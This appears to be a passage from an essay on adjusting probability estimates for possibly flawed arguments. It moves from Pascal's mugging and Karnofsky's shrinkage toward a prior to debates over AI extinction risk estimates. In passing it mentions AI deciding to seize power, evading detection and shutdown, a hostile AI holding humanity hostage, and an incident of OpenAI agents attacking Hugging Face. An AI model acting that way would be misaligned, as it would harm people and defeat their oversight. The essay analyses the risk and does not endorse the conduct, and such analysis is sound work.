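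Russell's other model allows for this. Pascal's prior for the true probability is a bell curve in log odds, centred on 10^-16 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. His estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Russell calculated that Pascal should cut an estimate of 10^-12 by a factor of 225 and raise one of 10^-20 about 1,500-fold. Both corrections move the estimate toward the prior, because an estimate far from the prior is more likely to contain a large error. With an estimate of 10^-12, Pascal could then resist an offer that looked worth 100 times his wallet, but not one that looked worth 1,000 times his wallet.

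These figures don't follow from the model as Russell describes it. After an estimate of 10^-12, the median for the true probability is about 1.7 × 10^-15, nearly 600 times lower. But expected value depends on the mean, which gives much more weight to the high end. The mean is about 2.6 × 10^-12, so Pascal should slightly raise his estimate. He should lower an estimate only if it is above about 4 × 10^-12. An estimate of 10^-10 would fall by a factor of about nine, and one of 10^-20 would rise about 900,000-fold. Russell is right about the direction of the correction for sufficiently high and low estimates, but under his model Pascal is less protected than he would be if the published figures were correct.

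With either set of figures, the discount depends on Pascal's estimate and not on the size of the promise. If he divides an apparent value by 225, the mugger can offer 226 times the wallet's worth, and a large enough offer overcomes any other finite discount too. Russell accepted that allowing for error changes how large the reward has to be, but that some reward is still large enough. He thought the discount could still help with practical choices, such as whether to fund mosquito nets or a speculative project with a small chance of a vast benefit. In those choices, nobody is adjusting the promise to overcome the donor's doubts.

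### Shrinking toward a prior

Karnofsky had argued for a stronger discount in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With this formula, three five-star reviews give a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

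For charities, Karnofsky replaced the number of reviews with the likely size of the error. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the best estimate is an average of the prior and the calculated value, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance. He measured value in units where an ordinary action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose someone claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is:

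X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Larger claims are worth less, so the mugger can't win by raising his offer.

This works where Russell's discount fails because the assumed error grows with the claim and the prior has very thin tails. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a value above 40 is less than one in 10^300. Using this prior means assuming from the start that enormous effects almost never happen. A prior with fatter tails can leave the mean very large even after the adjustment. Karnofsky's 2014 piece used medians because extremely fat-tailed distributions produced unrealistically high means, but maximizing expected value requires the mean.

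The 2014 piece also corrected the misreading that Karnofsky wanted people to lower a probability just because they were unsure of it. He wanted them to give a shaky calculation less weight relative to other evidence, such as the general experience that giving money to strangers who make extravagant promises is a bad idea. He would happily pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but would refuse a stranger on the street who claimed to offer the same thing.

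### Chappell and Thorstad

The philosophers Richard Yetter Chappell and David Thorstad disagree about a similar calculation for human extinction. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad argued that a high risk of extinction tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk adds only one. The benefit is astronomical only if humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk for a very long time afterwards. Thorstad thought this hypothesis was probably false.

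Chappell replied that a time of perils can't be ignored just because it is probably false. In *x-risk agnosticism*, he granted that the risk might stay constant but thought this far from certain, so a reasonable person should give some credence to a time of perils too. He later argued that even 1% credence would make the expected stakes high. Suppose we give 99% to the constant-risk model and 1% to a model in which humanity survives for ten million centuries if it gets through this one. Removing this century's 20% risk gains one century on the first model and two million on the second. The weighted average is about 20,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the second model.

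Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit", because it assigns the high-stakes hypothesis a substantial probability without new evidence for it. Anyone can invent more such hypotheses, such as Thorstad's "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas songs forever. Most detailed stories about the far future must have tiny probabilities, since they exclude one another. The time of perils also combines several strong claims: the risk is high now, will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-15. The second model would still add 20 centuries to the average at a probability of one in 100,000, but only about six seconds at 10^-15.

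Chappell's best answer is that he was correcting an inference and used the 1% only as an illustration. The stakes would be low only if the time of perils hypothesis had a negligible probability, and an "inconclusive" case for it doesn't establish that. He also rejects the idea that only his side has to argue for its priors. A commenter in the same discussion gave a reason to treat perils and carols differently. People don't want humanity to die out, so they are likely to work to keep the risk low, whereas hardly anyone would work toward endless carols. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, though it supports a fall in risk better than it supports a billion years of safety.

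Chappell and Thorstad are closer on method than their argument suggests. Chappell dismisses Pascal's mugger by giving his claim a vanishingly small probability, and accepts that an opposite possibility with equally high stakes could cancel the expected gain. Thorstad knows that an unlikely outcome can dominate an expected value. They disagree about the fallback probability, which is the probability of a long and safe future if the constant-risk model is wrong. A 10% chance that the model is wrong, multiplied by a 10% fallback, gives Chappell's 1%. If the fallback is 10^-14 instead, the result is 10^-15. The general unreliability of arguments can justify the 10% chance of a flaw, but it doesn't support either fallback.

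## Very high and very low estimates of AI risk

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Estimates range from below 1% to above 95%, and they often cover different events or periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, as Gold (2026) reported in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, are far more pessimistic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) described human extinction as "the expected outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with something like current methods. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cited a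 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

The table uses invented numbers to show what allowing for a flawed argument does at each end of this range.

| Internal probability | Trust in the argument | Fallback probability | External probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 5% | 71% |
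| 99% | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 10% | about 1% |

Trust in the argument is the same in both 99% cases, so the gap between 71% and 90% comes entirely from the fallback estimate. The low estimate rises a hundredfold, but with a fallback of 0.1% it would rise only to about 0.02%.

### The case against very high estimates

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why he distrusted estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. His own estimate was about 10%.

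One of his reasons was a selection effect. A small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community had put the same effort into looking for arguments against. In a discussion he quoted, his forecasting colleagues suggested that someone who hears the case and puts the danger below one in a million will probably work on something else rather than spend years on a rebuttal. They compared this to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so a fair-minded newcomer finds that the defenders have an answer to every common objection, whether or not they are right. They acknowledged that defenders of evolution also have an answer to every common creationist objection. The selection effect is therefore a reason to suspect that the argument has flaws nobody has written down, but it doesn't indicate how dangerous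 AI would be if the argument is flawed.

Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning built on imperfect concepts, which can be persuasive at every step and still fail because the concepts don't quite fit the world. Many of the early arguments were about AI systems quite unlike today's, such as an idealized agent that chooses the best action by considering every possible explanation of its observations. Some of those concerns apply to current systems, but he wasn't sure which. He compared such reasoning to the argument that a tax on land value can't distort anyone's decisions because the supply of land is fixed. In practice, someone has to measure what the land is worth, which can introduce inefficiency.

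Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for near-certain disaster in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected to the book's evidence, saying that it relies on "vague theoretical arguments" and parables. Their objection doesn't depend on their motives, though they do have an interest in the question, since critics say their own work is helping to destroy the world.

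Sempere suggested that his forecasting group ask what probability a model gives, whether the model is roughly correct, and what the probability is if it isn't. These are the three inputs of Ord and colleagues' formula. It seemed to him that some of the most alarmed people left out the last two. He also thought that unknown unknowns should move a very high estimate toward 50%. This assumes that the probability if the model is wrong is well below the estimate.

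### Default success and default failure

Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, challenged that assumption by separating two kinds of situation. In a default-success scenario, such as a commercial flight, accidents are rare and usually need several things to go wrong together. In a default-failure scenario, accidents are the norm. For example, a new computer program usually crashes the first time someone runs it, and fixing one bug often exposes the next.

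In the post, a hypothetical Alice gives a high P(doom), and Bob calls her overconfident because people are bad at predicting new technology. Langosco replied that Alice may be just as uncertain as Bob but believe that failure is the default. If a company's head of security thinks its system is insecure, learning that that person doesn't fully understand the system is not reassuring. People can also be right that a disaster is coming but wrong about the details, like those who said in February 2020 that there was about a 90% chance covid would be a disaster.

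Langosco accepted that doubts about a model are generally a reason to lower an estimate of 99%, and sketched how someone might do it. Almost every detailed scenario this person imagines ends in extinction, so the probability within the model is 99%. The model is almost certainly wrong, but "almost all surprises are bad", because a safety researcher who has misjudged what the first powerful AI will look like is less likely to control it. Some surprises would help, such as faster progress in understanding AI systems, or enough regulation to delay them by ten years. No single helpful surprise is likely, but together they might have a 10% chance of preventing extinction, which brings the overall estimate down to 90%.

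Most of that 90% comes from the fallback. If the model has only a 10% chance of being right, its 99% contributes less than ten percentage points, and the fallback has to be 89% to bring the total to 90%. A critic of the estimate should therefore ask where the 89% comes from.

A commenter under the post did so, objecting that default failure depends on assuming a superintelligence with more or less random goals, and "that's precisely the model that is being contested". Langosco agreed that the post alone should not convince a sceptic and that default failure needs separate arguments. Another commenter compared the situation to worrying about a bomb made from a hypothetical chemical, where the sceptic doubts whether anyone could make the chemical and whether it would explode, rather than whether someone could defuse the bomb.

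Both sides are right about different flaws. If Alice is wrong about a detail, such as which company builds the AI, disaster may be as likely as before. If she is wrong that AI will pursue goals of its own, disaster may be very unlikely. Suppose her argument gives a 99% probability of disaster but has a 30% chance of being flawed. That 30% includes a 20% chance that a detail is wrong, which would leave disaster 95% likely, and a 10% chance that a basic premise is wrong, which would leave it 5% likely. Her external probability is then about 89%. Swapping the 20% and 10% lowers it to about 80%.

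Langosco also argued that 90% isn't much harder to justify than 30%, because both are far above the near-zero risk of an ordinary new technology. This is partly true, since in log odds 30% is two thirds of the way from 0.1% to 90%. But it is misleading if the estimate depends on a single argument. With an internal probability of 99% and a fallback of 0.1%, an external probability of 30% allows a 70% chance that the argument is flawed, while one of 90% allows only a 9% chance.

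### Five stages to 2.6%

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a much lower figure in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He divided the route to disaster into five stages, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened:

- People build AI that could decide to seize power: 90%.
- Ordinary training fails to align it with human interests: 30%.
- More sophisticated methods fail too: 30%.
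- People don't catch it misbehaving and shut it down in time: 40%.
- It is able to kill or disempower everyone: 80%.

Multiplying these gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. He considers himself an optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but still thinks running such a risk is insane.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, praised that attitude but thought the calculation was an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who divide an event into stages often fail to raise the later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier stages have happened. They may also overlook other routes to the same result. And since they tend to choose middling probabilities, adding stages can make almost anything look improbable. In 2015, for example, Nate Silver estimated that Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination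 by multiplying six stages at 50% each.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. A candidate who gets through Silver's first three stages will very likely get through the rest. But even if an AI is misaligned and nobody has had a warning, he argued, human extinction is far from guaranteed. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities of all the claims an argument needs.

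Multiplying conditional probabilities is reasonable, but his estimates for the alignment stages look too independent. If ordinary training fails to align a powerful AI, the problem is probably harder than he expected, so other methods are also more likely to fail. Yet he gives each failure a 30% chance. Raising the second to 60% doubles the total to 5.2%.

Bentham's Bulldog had also defended his result by taking "the outside view on each step". Harms answered that someone could divide the next hundred years into single years and give humanity a seemingly modest 99% chance of surviving AI in each. That comes to a 63% chance of extinction within the century. Splitting a forecast into stages can therefore make the estimated risk too low if the analyst lists the steps needed for disaster, or too high if the analyst lists the steps needed for survival.

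The five stages also leave out some routes to disaster. Bentham's Bulldog separately put the probability of people using AI to cause one at about 8%, which brings the total to roughly 11% if the two risks don't overlap. Harms added that a single hostile AI could hold humanity hostage even if most AIs were aligned, and that competition could gradually push people out of power. He also thought there were probably dangers nobody had listed. The story in which humans stay in control also depends on many assumptions, any of which could fail.

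Harms considered Bentham's Bulldog arguably more confident than the writers he accused of overconfidence. A 2.6% chance of disaster means odds of about 37 to 1 in favor of safety, while a 95% chance means odds of 19 to 1 in favor of disaster. But this comparison treats even odds as the neutral starting point. For someone who started at 0.1%, 2.6% is a large increase. The estimate could therefore show confidence in safety or caution about a surprising argument, depending on the prior.

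Harms also stressed that the book's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence. Suppose there is a 70% chance that someone builds it, and a 95% chance of extinction if they do. The risk from this route is then about 67%. A reader who accepts the book's argument can still have a P(doom) much lower than 95%, because a worldwide ban might work.

Allowing for mistakes in the five-stage calculation raises its estimate of AI risk. If the calculation has an 80% chance of being sound, and the risk is 10% if it isn't, the estimate rises from 2.6% to about 4%. If the risk is instead 33% when the calculation is flawed, the estimate rises to about 9%.

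### Deferring to superforecasters

In 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gave probabilities to eleven claims in the debate about doom and combined them into an inside-view estimate of 37.5%. This seemed much too high to the writer, who cut it to 3.38% because past predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) gave low estimates, and AI developers and governments seemed calm.

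In 2026 the writer called this method completely wrong. It had treated each reason as evidence with a fixed strength and multiplied their effects. But the three reasons overlap. Each is partly the observation that most people were not expecting a disaster, so multiplying them counts that observation more than once. The writer also decided that most past prophets of doom were a poor comparison for leading AI scientists. Developers and officials had meanwhile become openly worried, partly because of incidents such as an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

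The new inside-view figure was 42.22%. This time the writer kept only the superforecasters' estimate, which was 0.88%, and gave it a weight of 60%:

(0.4 × 42.22%) + (0.6 × 0.88%) = 17.42%

Most of the rise from 3.38% came from changing the method, since the inside view had increased by less than five percentage points. An argument with eleven stages also produced a far higher figure than one with five, so having many stages does not necessarily make an estimate low.

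The calculation combines estimates of different events. The 0.88% comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, and is the median estimate of the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. That includes disasters most people survive, but leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die. For 2100, the median was 2.4%. Using that figure would raise the final estimate only to 18.3%, whereas giving the superforecasters a weight of 80% instead of 60% would lower it to 9.1%. The writer admitted that the 60% was largely arbitrary.

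This average has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula, with a 60% chance of a flaw and a fallback of 0.88%. But the superforecasters' estimate is a rival judgement that could also be wrong. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance it reached at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That suggests they underestimate AI progress, though it is weaker evidence that they underestimate the danger. If both they and the writer's model are wrong, the fallback could be higher or lower than both estimates.

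### Alexander on uncertainty about AI

Alexander has criticized using uncertainty to justify low estimates. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody could have foreseen the effects of the printing press, and that extinction from AI is a "distant possibility", like every other future we might imagine. Alexander responded on Astral Codex Ten with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, in which he named the mistake of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine.

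Alexander imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. There are dozens of stories about what the aliens might want, but listing 99 other possibilities doesn't make the chance that they kill everyone 1%. The historical record is also ambiguous. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander also counted about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. LessWrong users call this exchange "reference class tennis". Each player is proposing a different fallback in the formula.

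Scott Alexander also argued on Astral Codex Ten that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. This works for a meaningless question such as "are bloxors greeblic?", but Alexander's lottery example shows that 50% isn't always the right fallback. In 2023 he estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, so by his rule that figure needed a specific argument too.

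Cowen's better argument, which Alexander quoted but didn't answer, was that destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that keep a society working, so people who keep imagining the future will tend to become more pessimistic. If Cowen is right, the fact that nearly every scenario someone imagines ends in extinction is weak evidence for a 99% estimate. One of Langosco's commenters similarly gave little weight to imagined scenarios unless the person imagining them had a record of successful predictions in the field.

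Alexander has also not adopted the highest estimates. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025) contrasts people like him, who see perhaps a "5 or 15 or 30 percent" chance of catastrophe, with MIRI, whose estimate he guessed was between 95% and 99%. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of the book, noted that Alexander recommended it despite being much less certain of its main premise. Someone who gave 30% trust to an argument for a 99% chance of catastrophe, and would otherwise estimate 5%, would arrive at 33%. Alexander did not say that he calculated his estimate this way, but the example shows how someone can take MIRI's argument seriously and still reach a much lower estimate.

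In a 2026 exchange on X, Rob Bensinger of MIRI accused many effective altruists, whose movement has funded much of the work on AI safety, of using epistemic modesty selectively. He said they wanted proof that aligning AI was intractable before treating it that way, but assumed without proof that governments could not cooperate to slow AI down. Alexander replied that prominent people in this group had openly given high estimates, including 50% from Karnofsky, and that they didn't believe the situation was hopeless without a pause, so they hadn't said it was. People can give a lower estimate than MIRI's without using modesty as a tactic, but Bensinger's complaint does identify a real error, which is to doubt arguments for danger without equally doubting arguments that a proposed remedy will fail.

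In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) responded to an argument for low risk by Pinker, a psychologist, that intelligence isn't a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligence. Alexander answered that each generation of AI has been more capable than the last, and that Pinker had doubted further improvement several times since 2019. Progress will level off eventually, but Alexander saw no compelling reason to expect this just below human level. Even if a forecast of rapid progress is wrong, AI won't necessarily stop at a safe level. Alexander's argument supports a higher probability of very capable AI, but doesn't settle whether people could control it.

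### Refusing to give a number

Some critics object to stating any P(doom). According to Gold, most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate. But nobody has observed AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likewise asks "why not just make up a number". These are good reasons not to read much into the difference between 10% and 15%. They apply equally to an estimate of 0.01%, which would take even more knowledge to justify.

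In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) took his uncertainty as a reason to study the problem. He was "far too uncertain" to defend a particular position, but agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He had noticed that most of his objections were ones that occur to people when they first think about the subject, and that they already had standard replies. This makes it more likely that the reasoning behind his earlier lack of concern was flawed, although the replies could also be mistaken.

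People who decline to give a number still have to decide how to act. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) wrote that when philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, he often can't tell whether they think the probability is negligible or think we should ignore a non-negligible risk. Anyone who dismisses the risk because they think its probability is negligible needs a low fallback probability as well as an objection to the argument for doom.
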